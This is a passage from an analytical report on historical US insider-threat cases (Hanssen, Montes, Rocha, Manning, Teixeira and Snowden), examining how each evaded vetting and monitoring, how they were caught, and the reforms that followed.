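The investigators spread word in Moscow that the United States would pay well for information, which they hoped would convict Kelley. CBS News reported that they obtained a Russian intelligence file containing a tape of the mole talking to his handler. The voice was clearly not Kelley's. Some on the team suggested that Kelley had used an intermediary, until an FBI colleague recognised the speaker as Hanssen, who had been spying on and off for 21 years.

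The FBI gave Hanssen a post at headquarters in January 2001 so that it could watch him. On 12 February agents found $50,000 waiting for him at a drop site, and on 18 February they arrested him after he left a package at another drop site, in a park in Vienna, Virginia. He pleaded guilty in July. In May 2002 the court sentenced him to life in prison, where he died in 2023. Kelley, whom the FBI eventually exonerated, went back to the CIA and retired in 2006.

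### Skill or weak security

The Justice Department inspector general concluded that Hanssen was no "master spy" and had escaped detection because of long-standing weaknesses in the FBI. The bank account, the approach in the garage and the searches for his own name all support this conclusion. So does Hanssen's statement that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, though he had an interest in blaming the FBI.

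The conclusion holds best for the years after 1995, when his computer use left a record that someone only had to read. It is weaker for 1979 to 1981. He took about $21,000 then, some of which he said he gave to charity, and left so little trace that the authorities learned of his spying in that period only from his confession. Staying anonymous also took skill, and it hindered the FBI's best method of finding moles, which is to recruit someone on the other side who can name them. He also knew when to stop, and twice went years without contact.

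Szady's defence was that the FBI could not analyse every employee's finances, and that a hacked computer or an expensive home improvement does not by itself point to a spy. This is fair for each clue on its own. But the bureau had no office that collected such reports, so nobody could connect the hacking with Wauck's story about the cash.

### Reforms and later reviews

After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI created a Security Division and gave polygraph tests to about 500 senior managers. It later added the polygraph to the reinvestigations it carried out every five years and introduced random tests.

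The FBI also made its case system more open for a time. In October 2001, investigators of the September 11 attacks complained that restrictions were keeping relevant files from them, and senior managers removed many of the restrictions with less than a day's notice. The bureau's security staff had essentially no part in the decision. The Webster Commission accepted that the change might be defensible but objected to how the managers had made it.

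In 2003 the inspector general made 21 recommendations, including real-time audits of access to sensitive cases and annual financial disclosure. The case system was still insecure more than two years after Hanssen's arrest. The FBI replied that improving it "would not be a smart business decision" because a replacement was coming. It abandoned the replacement in January 2005.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress* (2007) found that the bureau had made significant progress on most points but had not fully carried out some of the most important ones. Between 2001 and 2005, the number of people subject to random and periodic polygraph tests had risen from 550 to 18,384. After resisting for several years, the FBI had agreed to have one unit work only on possible spies in its own ranks. But security officers who interviewed staff for reinvestigations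 still saw only the employee's completed questionnaire.

The same review examined the newer case of Leandro Aragoncillo, who joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst in 2004 after passing a polygraph test. His credit report showed heavy debts, but the bureau did not look into them further. That November a colleague noticed search results for "Philippines" and "corruption" on his screen, although his group worked on terrorism. She told the security officer the same day, saying that people had become more careful since Hanssen. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the officer doubted there was a problem because anyone walking past could see Aragoncillo's screen. Aragoncillo printed 101 sensitive documents and sent them to current and former Philippine officials before his arrest in September 2005. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year sentence.

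## Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency, 1985 to 2001

Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her sixteen years at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military intelligence to the defense secretary and the armed forces. She had agreed to work for Cuba before she applied to DIA, unlike Ames and Hanssen, who began spying after joining their agencies. She became DIA's senior analyst on Cuba. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, seven months after it arrested Hanssen.

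The fullest official account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Censors cut much of it before its release, especially the passages on her polygraph test and on how investigators identified her. The reviewers interviewed Montes and read more than 40 transcripts of her debriefings, so their account of her motives and methods relies largely on what she said.

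### Recruitment at university

Montes joined the Justice Department as a clerk typist in December 1979 and became a paralegal, handling requests for the release of government records. When the FBI checked her background in March 1980, people who knew her called her loyal and very moral, and she qualified for access to top secret and compartmented material. The FBI probably judged her correctly, since she did not meet a Cuban intelligence officer until more than four years later.

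Between 1982 and 1984 Montes took a graduate course in Latin American studies at Johns Hopkins University. She came to hate US support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In the summer of 1984 a fellow student, who was secretly helping Cuban intelligence, asked if she would meet friends who needed news articles about Nicaragua translated. That December she had dinner in New York with one of these friends, a Cuban intelligence officer, and agreed at once to help. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba via Madrid and Prague. Jose Cohen, a former Cuban intelligence agent quoted by The Cipher Brief, has written that Cuba considers recruiting at American universities a "top priority".

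Montes's job at the Justice Department gave her access only to narrow and mostly old secrets, so in June 1985 she applied to DIA. She always insisted this was her own idea, but during plea negotiations in 2002 her lawyer said the Cubans had specifically targeted her to apply there and had helped with the application. She had also applied to the Naval Investigative Service, which rejected her.

### What the vetting found

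Unlike the CIA and the NSA, DIA did not give applicants a polygraph test in 1985. Montes knew this when she applied, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. She started on 30 September with an interim top secret clearance. The following February, DIA gave her access to compartmented intelligence before her background investigation was complete, because it was short of analysts on El Salvador. It justified the waiver partly by citing the FBI's 1980 check, which was done before Cuba recruited her.

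The new investigation, completed in June 1986, raised doubts. Montes had claimed a master's degree from Johns Hopkins, which did not award it until 1988, after she had paid a debt to the university. A Justice Department official had suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy on Nicaragua. She replied that a citizen had the right to disagree with the government. She was still on probation, and DIA considered dismissing her, but officials could not agree whether the security staff or the personnel office should handle her case, and neither took formal action.

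In 1991, at her first reinvestigation, Montes admitted that she had lied on her application about the date of an earlier incident, apparently drug use. It had happened in 1982, but she had dated it to 1979, before she worked for the government. The reviewer wrote that she seemed to "twist the truth" to suit herself, but considered the lie too old to act on, and DIA renewed her access. The next March she requested her own security file under the Privacy Act, a procedure she knew well from the Justice Department. DIA sent her the investigative reports, and she photographed them for the Cubans, who were mainly interested that an American official could obtain such a file.

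By 1994 Montes had also passed a DIA polygraph test. The published report does not explain how, but it recommends new equipment and training to detect countermeasures, the techniques people use to distort the result. The inspector general still wanted DIA to test every applicant for a job with top secret access. He argued that four other spies would never have applied for posts that required a polygraph. Even an inaccurate test can deter people, but Montes did not face one when she joined DIA in 1985, and she had been a spy for years by the time she did.

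### Politics without payment

Montes told her debriefers that she had a "moral right" to give Cuba information, because she believed the United States was mistreating it and might invade. She said she would have refused any offer of payment. The inspector general found no credible evidence that she received anything like the sums paid to Ames and Hanssen. She lived alone in a modest flat and was known for being frugal. A search of bank deposits, which did much to expose Ames, would have produced little in her case.

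She was also good at her job. DIA made her a full-time Nicaragua specialist in 1990. Nicaraguans voted out the government she admired that year, and she then looked for a way to work on Cuba, getting the post in February 1993. She briefed senior officials, and George Tenet, then the CIA's deputy director, presented her with one of the highest awards in US intelligence. Her colleagues called her the "Queen of Cuba", according to CNN (2016). Some analysts outside the Defense Department, however, thought less of her work and found her inflexible.

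Many colleagues knew Montes's opinions on Cuba and Nicaragua, but apparently none thought them extreme enough to worry about. She had learned from her 1986 security interview to be more careful about expressing them. At work she tried to say and write only what she could support with available intelligence.

### Exfiltration by memory

Guards at DIA searched bags at random, and Montes assumed the agency could trace what she did on its computers. She decided early on never to take a classified document out of the building. Instead, she memorised the contents of documents at work and wrote them out at home. She searched only for subjects she could justify looking up for her job, and told the Cubans she would not search for anything else.

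Because Montes memorised information instead of copying it, controls on copying had nothing to record. She downloaded no files at work, and her searches looked normal because she was also a conscientious Cuba analyst. The inspector general gave DIA's monitoring some credit, since warnings about it may have stopped her from downloading documents. Memorising also limited how much she could steal. Hanssen handed over thousands of pages on subjects far outside his work, and nobody could memorise a file of AI model weights. But Montes could still do great damage with short facts because she knew which ones mattered.

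Montes left traces of her spying at home, on a laptop she had bought in October 1996. FBI agent Stephen McCoy's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant, and Search Warrants* describes messages that agents recovered from it. In one, her handler thanked her for information about a US intelligence officer who was coming to Cuba undercover, and said the Cubans had been waiting for him "with open arms". In the same message, the handler encouraged her to attend a US war game that December, which she did. In another, Montes told the Cubans about a top secret programme on the day she gained access to it, adding that only one other person in her office knew of it.

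Montes encrypted her reports and saved them on floppy disks. Every two or three weeks she met a handler, usually at a restaurant near a Washington Metro station. FBI agent Peter Lapp, quoted by OnCuba News, described the meetings as long Sunday lunches at which she handed over a disk. She received instructions by shortwave radio as numbers read aloud in Spanish, and a program on her laptop turned the numbers into text. To reply, she called a pager from a public telephone and entered a code, typically meaning "I received message" or "Danger", according to the Associated Press (2002).

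The handler's message told Montes to stop delivering printed or photographed material "for the time being". This suggests that the Cubans had received some or expected it, which casts some doubt on the claim that she memorized everything she passed to them. The material could have been the security file she photographed, which DIA had lawfully released to her. The inspector general found no evidence that she ever took a classified document from work.

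### A colleague's report in 1996

On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two small aircraft flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida. The next day the Pentagon called Montes in to help. A co-worker heard that she had taken a phone call there, become visibly agitated and left at about eight, two hours early. Montes later said she had been exhausted.

In April the co-worker reported Montes to DIA. He had noticed that the day before the attack, officials met members of a Washington research group who had just returned from Cuba, and that Montes had arranged the meeting. Soon after the attack, a representative of the group told the press that the United States shared the blame. The co-worker suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated all this to influence American opinion, and that Montes had helped.

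A DIA agent did not interview Montes until 13 November. At first she thought the interview was part of her routine reinvestigation, then under way, and she relaxed when she realised he was asking about the aircraft. Her answers were satisfactory, according to the inspector general, and other officials who knew about the meeting confirmed what she said about it. CNN reported that the agent, Scott Carmichael, still felt she was hiding something. He had nothing to pursue and dropped the matter. In the message on her laptop, her handler told her to be at the Friendship Heights Metro station on 23 November, ten days after the interview.

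The colleague was right about Montes, but he had tied his suspicion to a theory about one incident. When DIA could not substantiate the theory, it dropped the suspicion too. It is hard to say what else DIA could have done, since leaving work early is hardly grounds for searching someone's home. Colleagues also make reports for bad reasons. When a DIA employee on loan to the FBI warned people about Montes on another occasion, an investigator concluded that the employee simply disliked her. The reinvestigation finished in March 1997 without noting any security concern. Two months later, DIA admitted her to the secret programme, which she described to the Cubans that same day.

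### Matching an unknown agent to a name

By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in US intelligence. It knew the agent had travelled to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, at a particular time. Early on, investigators thought the agent most likely worked at the CIA. They looked for passenger records of military flights, but the Air Force routinely destroyed these after six months.

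Another clue contained the word "safe", which meant nothing special to the FBI but was the name of a classified message system at DIA. In September 2000 Carmichael and a colleague learned of the FBI's basic clues, and by DIA's account they identified Montes the same day. Her travel vouchers confirmed a trip that matched the clues. Carmichael had interviewed her four years earlier because of the co-worker's report, so the report may have helped after all by making her name familiar to him when he later saw it on a list.

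The FBI at first rejected Montes as a suspect, and DIA's agents needed several angry meetings to change its mind. An FBI supervisor defended the search as thorough, saying that his agents were eliminating leads in order and had not yet reached the Defense Department. The inspector general thought that a formal written referral might have got a quicker response, but DIA replied that the FBI usually took eight or nine months to answer one. The FBI had the description, while DIA had the travel records and knew its own computer systems. A Defense Department counterintelligence official told the reviewers that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky". The review blamed rivalry between agencies and poor sharing of information for allowing Montes to continue for years.

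Investigators found another Cuban spy, Kendall Myers of the State Department, in much the same way. According to Spyscape's *A Spycatcher’s Story*, Robert Booth turned the clues into a profile, ran a computer search that produced 20 suspects, and read their personnel files.

### The investigation and arrest

The FBI now had to collect evidence without alerting Montes, and at least 85 Defense Department employees knew of the investigation. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that Robert Hanssen also knew, because the head of the FBI's Cuba unit had told him, unaware that he was spying for Russia.

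On 25 May 2001 FBI agents secretly entered Montes's home and copied the laptop's hard drive. The FBI recovered the messages she had deleted, because deleting a file did not erase its text. The recovered text included her handler's instruction to destroy each message with a special program. Agents also found 150 groups of numbers on the drive that exactly matched a Spanish-language radio broadcast from February 1999. Over the summer they watched her call a pager from public telephones, although she owned a mobile phone.

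The FBI wanted more time, hoping she would lead it to other members of the network. But after the 11 September attacks, DIA assigned her to a team that would assess bomb damage in Afghanistan, and DIA's director wanted her gone before the bombing started. Agents arrested her at her office on 21 September. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage in March 2002, and in October the court sentenced her to 25 years in prison.

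### Victor Manuel Rocha and recruitment before vetting

In December 2023 federal prosecutors charged Victor Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia, with secretly acting as an agent of Cuba since at least 1981, the year he joined the State Department. An undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban intelligence officer had met him three times, and Rocha had talked about his decades of work for Cuba. The charges were for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he had passed on particular secrets, as they would have in an espionage case. He pleaded guilty in April 2024, and the court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

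Reinvestigations work best when a person changes, as Ames did when he suddenly became rich. Montes was already a spy when she joined DIA. The five supervisors and co-workers whom investigators questioned in 1991 all spoke well of her, but none had known her before she began spying.

DIA's best chance to dismiss Montes came in 1986, when it knew she had falsely claimed a degree. Most people who exaggerate their qualifications are not spies, but an agency can dismiss a probationary employee for lying to it without evidence of espionage. The inspector general recommended that security officers, personnel specialists, polygraph examiners and psychologists assess applicants together, as they did at the CIA and the NSA. DIA agreed in principle but said it might need more money.

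Screening people for their political opinions would have been a poor substitute. Montes's views were lawful, and most of her fellow students shared them. Such screening could also have missed Rocha, who told the undercover agent that he had spent years pretending to be a right-winger.

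## Chelsea Manning in 2010 and Jack Teixeira in 2023

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent hundreds of thousands of classified files to WikiLeaks in early 2010. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Both were in their early twenties and held junior ranks. Unlike Ames, Hanssen and Montes, neither worked for a foreign intelligence service, and the files they took became public. After Manning's leak, the president ordered every agency with a classified network to set up an insider-threat programme, and Teixeira's unit worked under the resulting rules.

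### Manning's work and her access

The Army Court of Criminal Appeals set out the facts of the case in its 2018 opinion, *United States v. Manning*, published by FindLaw. Manning joined the Army in 2007, trained as an intelligence analyst and signed two nondisclosure agreements. In June 2008 she made a slide show to warn other soldiers against posting sensitive information on the internet. She arrived at Forward Operating Base Hammer, near Baghdad, in October 2009, with a clearance that included compartmented material. By all accounts she was an excellent analyst for her rank and experience.

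Part of her job was to download field reports of attacks and other incidents and plot them on maps. She did this on SIPRNet, a Defense Department network for information classified up to secret. She could also use it to reach the equivalent reports from Afghanistan, assessments of the prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, and State Department cables from embassies around the world.

The government had widened this kind of access after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks found that several agencies had held pieces of the plot but failed to put them together. The FBI dropped many of its internal restrictions within weeks of the attacks, and in 2004 Congress passed a law to make agencies share what they knew about terrorism. The State Department made its cables searchable over SIPRNet through a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. This made sense because an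 analyst in Iraq might need a cable from Jordan or Syria, and nobody could say in advance which one. But the same analyst could also read a cable from Reykjavik without giving a reason.

### What she copied

Manning first copied the incident reports from both wars, covering 2004 to 2009, onto a compact disc at her workplace. She took the disc to her quarters and uploaded the reports to WikiLeaks in January 2010 while on leave in Maryland. In an accompanying note, she called them "possibly one of the more significant documents of our time".

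Back in Iraq she sent a video of a helicopter attack and the Reykjavik cable, which concerned a dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands. In March she asked Julian Assange, who ran WikiLeaks, whether the Guantanamo assessments would be valuable. He said they would, and she sent him 700 of them. She also sent an Army counterintelligence report that called WikiLeaks a threat to national security, and a classified report on an airstrike investigation. She had copied the airstrike report from a database of US Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East.

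Manning put an unauthorised download program on her work computer to collect the State Department cables, and it copied about 250,000 of them in the background. She had signed a policy that forbade such software, but it relied on her to comply. WikiLeaks had published the whole collection by September 2011.

Manning carried all of this out of the building on writable discs. She told an acquaintance online that people in her unit constantly brought unmarked discs of music and films in and out, so hers drew no attention. "The culture fed opportunities," she wrote. She was describing her own success and may have exaggerated, but she did get the discs out.

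### Warnings about her behaviour

Manning's superiors knew she was in distress. Witnesses at her pretrial hearing and court-martial described a counselling session in December 2009 at which she overturned a table and another soldier had to restrain her. Her supervisor, Master Sergeant Paul Adkins, wrote memoranda about her mental state, but she kept her post and her access to classified information. After she struck a colleague on 8 May 2010, her commanders moved her out of the intelligence section. By then she had sent WikiLeaks nearly everything she would leak. About five days later she downloaded some 74,000 military email addresses from an unclassified network, although prosecutors offered no evidence that she passed them on.

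None of this pointed to a leak, since many soldiers in a war zone are angry or unhappy and hardly any of them copy a database. But her commanders could have decided that someone in her state should stop handling secrets for a while, even without foreseeing a leak. Doing so in December, before the first upload, would probably have prevented all of her leaks.

### Adrian Lamo's tip

On 20 May 2010 Manning began chatting with Adrian Lamo, a computer hacker, and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her to the authorities on 25 May, and the Army confined her about five days later. The detection lag was roughly four months from the first upload. WikiLeaks had posted the Army's own counterintelligence report on 15 March and the helicopter video on 5 April, so it was obvious for more than two months that someone was leaking. The court's account does not attribute her discovery to any monitoring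 system. If she had not confided in Lamo, the lag could have been much longer.

### The verdict and the sentence

Manning pleaded guilty to some of the charges, including sending WikiLeaks more than 75 classified cables. On 30 July 2013 the military judge, Colonel Denise Lind, convicted her of most of the rest, including six counts of disclosing defence information under the Espionage Act, five of stealing government records, one of computer fraud, one of wantonly causing intelligence to be published, and breaches of Army regulations. Lind acquitted Manning of one further Espionage Act count and of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge, which carried a possible life sentence.

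Manning was authorised to see the cables, and she argued that she therefore could not have committed computer fraud by fetching them with a different program. The appeal court upheld her conviction because the program had bypassed the portal she was supposed to use. It added that if she had clicked through the portal for each of the 75 cables, the case would have raised "a different issue".

Lind sentenced her to 35 years and a dishonourable discharge on 21 August 2013. The next day Manning announced that she was transgender, as Courthouse News reported. The trial record uses her former name, Bradley Manning. On 17 January 2017 President Barack Obama commuted her prison term to the time she had served plus 120 days, and she left prison that May. The commutation left her convictions in place. In 2018 the appeal court reduced one theft conviction, because it was not persuaded that the email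 addresses were worth more than $1,000, and upheld all the others.

### Harm and public interest

Officials at first feared that the leak would get people killed. The incident files could identify Afghans and Iraqis who had helped US forces. Manning had told WikiLeaks that the data was already free of anything identifying sources, but after WikiLeaks published the Afghan reports, reporters found the names of such people in them. In July 2010 Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior US military officer, said that WikiLeaks might already have blood on its hands. At Manning's sentencing hearing, Patrick Kennedy, a senior State Department official, testified that some foreign contacts had become less willing to speak frankly to American diplomats.

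The evidence that the leak caused deaths was much weaker. Robert Carr, a retired brigadier general who had led the Pentagon's review of the leak, testified that he knew of nobody named in the files whom the Taliban had killed as a result. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, said in November 2010 that the consequences for foreign policy were "fairly modest". The harm Kennedy described is hard to disprove, because nobody can count conversations that did not take place.

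The appeal court held that Manning had "jeopardized national security", but it did not need to measure the damage. For the theft charges, prosecutors only had to show that the records were worth more than $1,000. A DIA counterintelligence expert testified about what foreign buyers would pay for such information, which is evidence of its value to an adversary but not evidence that an adversary gained anything from it.

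Manning's defenders point to what the public learned. The video showed a US helicopter crew killing a group of people in Baghdad in 2007, including two employees of the news agency Reuters. Reuters had tried and failed to obtain the footage through official channels. The monitoring group Iraq Body Count estimated that the Iraq reports recorded about 15,000 civilian deaths that nobody had previously counted. Manning told Lamo that she could have sold the material to Russia or China but thought it belonged in the public domain. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported her appeal, according to the Courage Foundation's *Military court rejects Chelsea Manning's appeal*.

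The court rejected the argument that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected her. The public-interest case for releasing the video is far stronger than the case for releasing the cables, because Manning could have watched the video and judged it, but she can't have read 250,000 cables before she copied them.

### Executive Order 13587

Obama signed *Executive Order 13587*, published in the Federal Register (2011), on 7 October 2011. Dark Reading's *Executive order is designed to secure information sharing* reported that the order was meant to prevent another leak like the one to WikiLeaks, and that some agencies had already restricted writable discs and removable drives. The order left in place the information sharing that followed September 2001. Its first sentence says that security requires classified information to be "shared immediately with authorized users around the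 world", before turning to how to protect it.

The order covered contractors and every agency that used a classified computer network. Each agency head had to appoint a senior official to oversee the sharing and protection of classified information, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess the agency's own compliance every year. A steering committee of senior officials received those assessments and reported to the president. The defense secretary and the director of the NSA, from which Edward Snowden took a large number of files in 2013, became jointly responsible for technical standards.

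It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The task force had a year to issue minimum standards binding on the whole executive branch. Obama issued them in November 2012, some weeks late. They required agencies to monitor what users did on classified networks, train staff to recognise and report warning signs, and give insider-threat staff access to personnel and security records.

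The task force could assess agencies' programmes, but it had to consult an agency's head before examining the agency's systems. No one could use the programme to deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. These limits are reasonable, but they meant that much depended on each agency and on the supervisors on each shift.

### Teixeira's post

Teixeira helped maintain the computer and communications networks of the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. He had a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence because the equipment he looked after carried such material. His job did not require him to read reports on the war in Ukraine, but his account on the top-secret network let him open them.

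Teixeira shared what he read with a group on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. At first he typed out the contents of reports, and later he posted photographs of printed pages. GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) reports that the group was mostly young men interested in guns and the military, and that he also exchanged racist and sexist memes with them. He seems to have wanted to impress them, and unlike Manning he did not set out to inform the public. Other people copied the documents to larger sites, and the documents eventually reached pro-Russian military bloggers.

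### What his superiors saw

Teixeira kept his access to classified intelligence after each of three incidents described in internal Air Force memoranda, which prosecutors filed in court in May 2023. In September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes from classified intelligence and putting them in his pocket, and his superiors told him to stop. In October he asked very specific questions at an intelligence briefing. His superiors again told him to stop digging into intelligence, and offered to let him retrain for a job in which he could do so legitimately. On 30 January 2023 a master sergeant saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work.

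The Air Force Inspector General released a report on Teixeira's unit on 11 December 2023. According to *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023), its main conclusion was that members of the unit had intentionally failed to report security concerns and that the unit had a poor security culture. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had helped Teixeira leak. But a few people in his chain of command knew of several incidents and did not give security officials the full details, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general thought that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by months.

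The warnings about Teixeira were much more specific than those about Manning. Manning had overturned a table, which could have meant many things. Teixeira, a network technician, pocketed notes on classified intelligence and carried on after his superiors told him to stop. That was a security incident in itself, and the people who saw it understood this well enough to write it down.

### The controls on paper

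The rules already required nearly everything that could have stopped Teixeira. The need-to-know rule applied to him as it did to any analyst, but the network did not enforce it, and his unit made it even less clear by encouraging technicians to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand the purpose of their work. His superiors were required to report security concerns but chose to handle them informally.

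The restrictions on discs and drives did not apply to paper. Teixeira worked nights, when few people were in the building, and the inspector general found that nobody was checking what the night shift printed. Continuous vetting did not help either, since it does not cover what a person reads at work.

Systems also logged what he opened. On 6 April 2023, the day newspapers first reported the leak, Teixeira searched classified reports for the word "leak", according to an FBI affidavit. Hanssen had searched for his own name more than twenty years earlier. In both cases, investigators used the logs only once they were looking for a culprit or already had one. The FBI identified Teixeira through a member of the chat group and Discord's account records, and arrested him on 13 April, seven months after the first memorandum. The New York Times traced posts that appeared to be his back to February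 2022, which would mean the leak took more than a year to detect.

### Punishment in the unit and in court

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. It relieved the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units, MPR News reported in *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. Prosecutors asked for nearly 17 years in prison and, according to *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years on federal charges* (Katersky and Deliso, 2024), called his leak one of the most "significant and consequential" violations of the Espionage Act in American history. Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him on 12 November 2024 to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised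 release, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, announced in *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. In March 2025 he pleaded guilty at a court-martial to obstructing justice and received a dishonourable discharge.

Teixeira leaked hundreds of documents, while Manning leaked hundreds of thousands. Teixeira had no evident use for that many files, because he wanted fresh secrets to show his friends. The smaller number is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions on removable media introduced after Manning's case worked, though they may well have made bulk copying harder. Many of the documents he chose were top secret, a higher classification than anything on the network Manning copied from.

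## Edward Snowden at the NSA, 2013

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's own. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency's centre in Hawaii, copied a very large number of classified files in 2012 and 2013 and gave some of them to journalists. In June 2013 the Justice Department charged him with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. He flew to Russia that month.

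The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee adopted it unanimously that September and published a censored version in December. Snowden had not returned to face the charges, and to avoid disturbing a future trial, the committee's staff did not interview him or any likely witness. Instead, they spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues. Much of what the committee wrote about his character is therefore third-hand.

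### What the background checks missed

Snowden first received a top-secret clearance in 2005, for a job at the reception desk of a University of Maryland research centre. He joined the CIA as a computer technician in 2006 and quarrelled with his superiors. At his first overseas post, a supervisor recorded six counselling sessions with him between October 2007 and April 2008. In 2009 he left the CIA to work on NSA computer systems for Perot Systems, a contractor that Dell soon bought.

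The NSA checked Snowden's record in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database on 31 March 2009, found nothing against him and approved him a week later. About three weeks after the check, an entry that could have raised questions appeared in his record, but the database failed to alert the NSA. Censors removed the details of the entry from the published review. In 2010, when Dell tried to move Snowden to a CIA contract, the CIA saw the entry and refused him access to its information. The committee could not establish whether the NSA would have acted differently if it had known about the entry.

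His periodic reinvestigation, also due in 2010, was another chance to find the problem. US Investigations Services (USIS), a private firm that carried out background checks for the government, finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing adverse. After the leak, the government's counterintelligence executive reviewed the file and called the work incomplete. The investigators had not verified his CIA employment or spoken to his supervisors there. They had not independently checked his account of a past security violation. For character references, they had relied on the two people he listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

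In October 2013, the Justice Department's *US Government Intervenes in False Claims Lawsuit Against United States Investigations Services* announced that the government had joined a lawsuit against USIS. Blake Percival, a former executive at the firm, had accused it of "dumping", or sending the government files as complete without the full quality review that its contract required. The government alleged that the practice ran from at least March 2008 to at least September 2012. Snowden's reinvestigation falls within those dates, but Nate Raymond of Reuters reported that the lawsuit was separate from the questions about his file.

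USIS and its parent company settled in August 2015. Raymond wrote that they would pay $30 million, but the Justice Department said they gave up at least $30 million that they claimed the government owed them. Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015) noted that USIS admitted no guilt. No court found it liable.

Snowden took another polygraph test in early 2012, before his move to Hawaii. The first session was inconclusive, and he passed the second.

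### An administrator in Hawaii

Snowden moved to Hawaii at the end of March 2012, still employed by Dell. He worked as a systems administrator in a tunnel the government had built to assemble aircraft during the Second World War. One of his tasks was to move large numbers of files between the NSA's internal servers. According to SBS's *Comment*, he moved documents to a part of the network where the NSA would tag them so it could track who read and shared them. The NSA wanted the tags partly to catch people who copied documents improperly.

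Lonny Anderson, the NSA's chief technologist, said that Snowden could open most of what he took because of his clearance for compartmented intelligence, not because he was an administrator. Techdirt's *NSA Admits Lots Of People Could Have Done What Snowden Did* (2013) pointed out that, if so, thousands of other people at the agency could have read the same files. Anderson said that Snowden's administrator rights let him remove the files from the network, which an ordinary user could not have done, and that the NSA had no alert for an administrator who removed data. Techdirt was sceptical of Anderson's account because the NSA had contradicted its own earlier statements about the case.

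The House Intelligence Committee found that Snowden used his administrator rights to search other employees' personal network drives, including those of people deciding on a job he had applied for, and that he obtained several colleagues' log-in credentials. According to an NSA memo to Congress, reported in MPR News' *NSA* (2014), Snowden captured a password that a civilian co-worker entered, which gave him access to more classified material. The co-worker did not know what Snowden intended, and later lost his clearance and resigned. Snowden denied the accusation, saying "I never stole any passwords".

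### The months of copying

The committee dates the start of the mass downloading to 12 July 2012. Defense Department auditors later dated the copying to between August 2012 and May 2013. Snowden began with automated download tools that the NSA kept on its network for administrators. The tools collected whole sets of internal web pages, whether or not the pages concerned surveillance or privacy.

Large transfers were part of Snowden's job, so the volume did not trigger an alert. The House Intelligence Committee also found that his type of desktop computer left a loophole in the network's security, and saw no evidence that the NSA had known about it. NPR's *Officials* (2013) reported that his supervisors had seen him moving documents but had not realised he was making copies.

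The first warning sign came in 2012, when a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive held far more data than most people's and asked him why. He gave an explanation that fitted his duties and seems to have satisfied the colleague. A supervisor could have compared the files on the drive with Snowden's assigned work, but nobody appears to have done so.

At the end of March 2013, Snowden took a new post in Hawaii as an analyst for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, where he helped defend military networks against foreign hackers and had access to more documents. His new desk did not have the type of computer he had been using to take files, so after hours he drove twenty minutes back to his old building, though his new job gave him no reason to go there.

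He had already contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the film-maker Laura Poitras in January. On 15 May he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks' unpaid leave for medical treatment. Four days later he flew to Hong Kong.

Snowden's leave ended on Friday 31 May, and Booz Allen noticed his absence and began looking for him the following Monday. It reported him to the NSA's security office on Wednesday 5 June, the day The Guardian published Greenwald's first article. The committee does not say whether the report or the article came first. Four days later Snowden named himself as the source. Nearly eleven months had passed between the first mass download and his detection, and nothing in the published account indicates that a monitoring system found him.

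### Accessed, copied, shared and published

The usual figure is 1.5 million documents, but it is unclear exactly what it counts. The House Intelligence Committee writes that Snowden "removed" more than 1.5 million documents from two top-secret networks, excluding another 374,000 that were blank. Its September press release, *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), states the number as fact. In December, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) called it "an estimated 1.5 million".

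Senior intelligence officials had been less certain. Keith Alexander, who headed the NSA at the time of the leak, said the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said his agency assumed that Snowden had taken every document he could reach. Barton Gellman quotes both men in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. The figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what Snowden copied, based partly on what he had accessed, and it does not measure how much he passed on.

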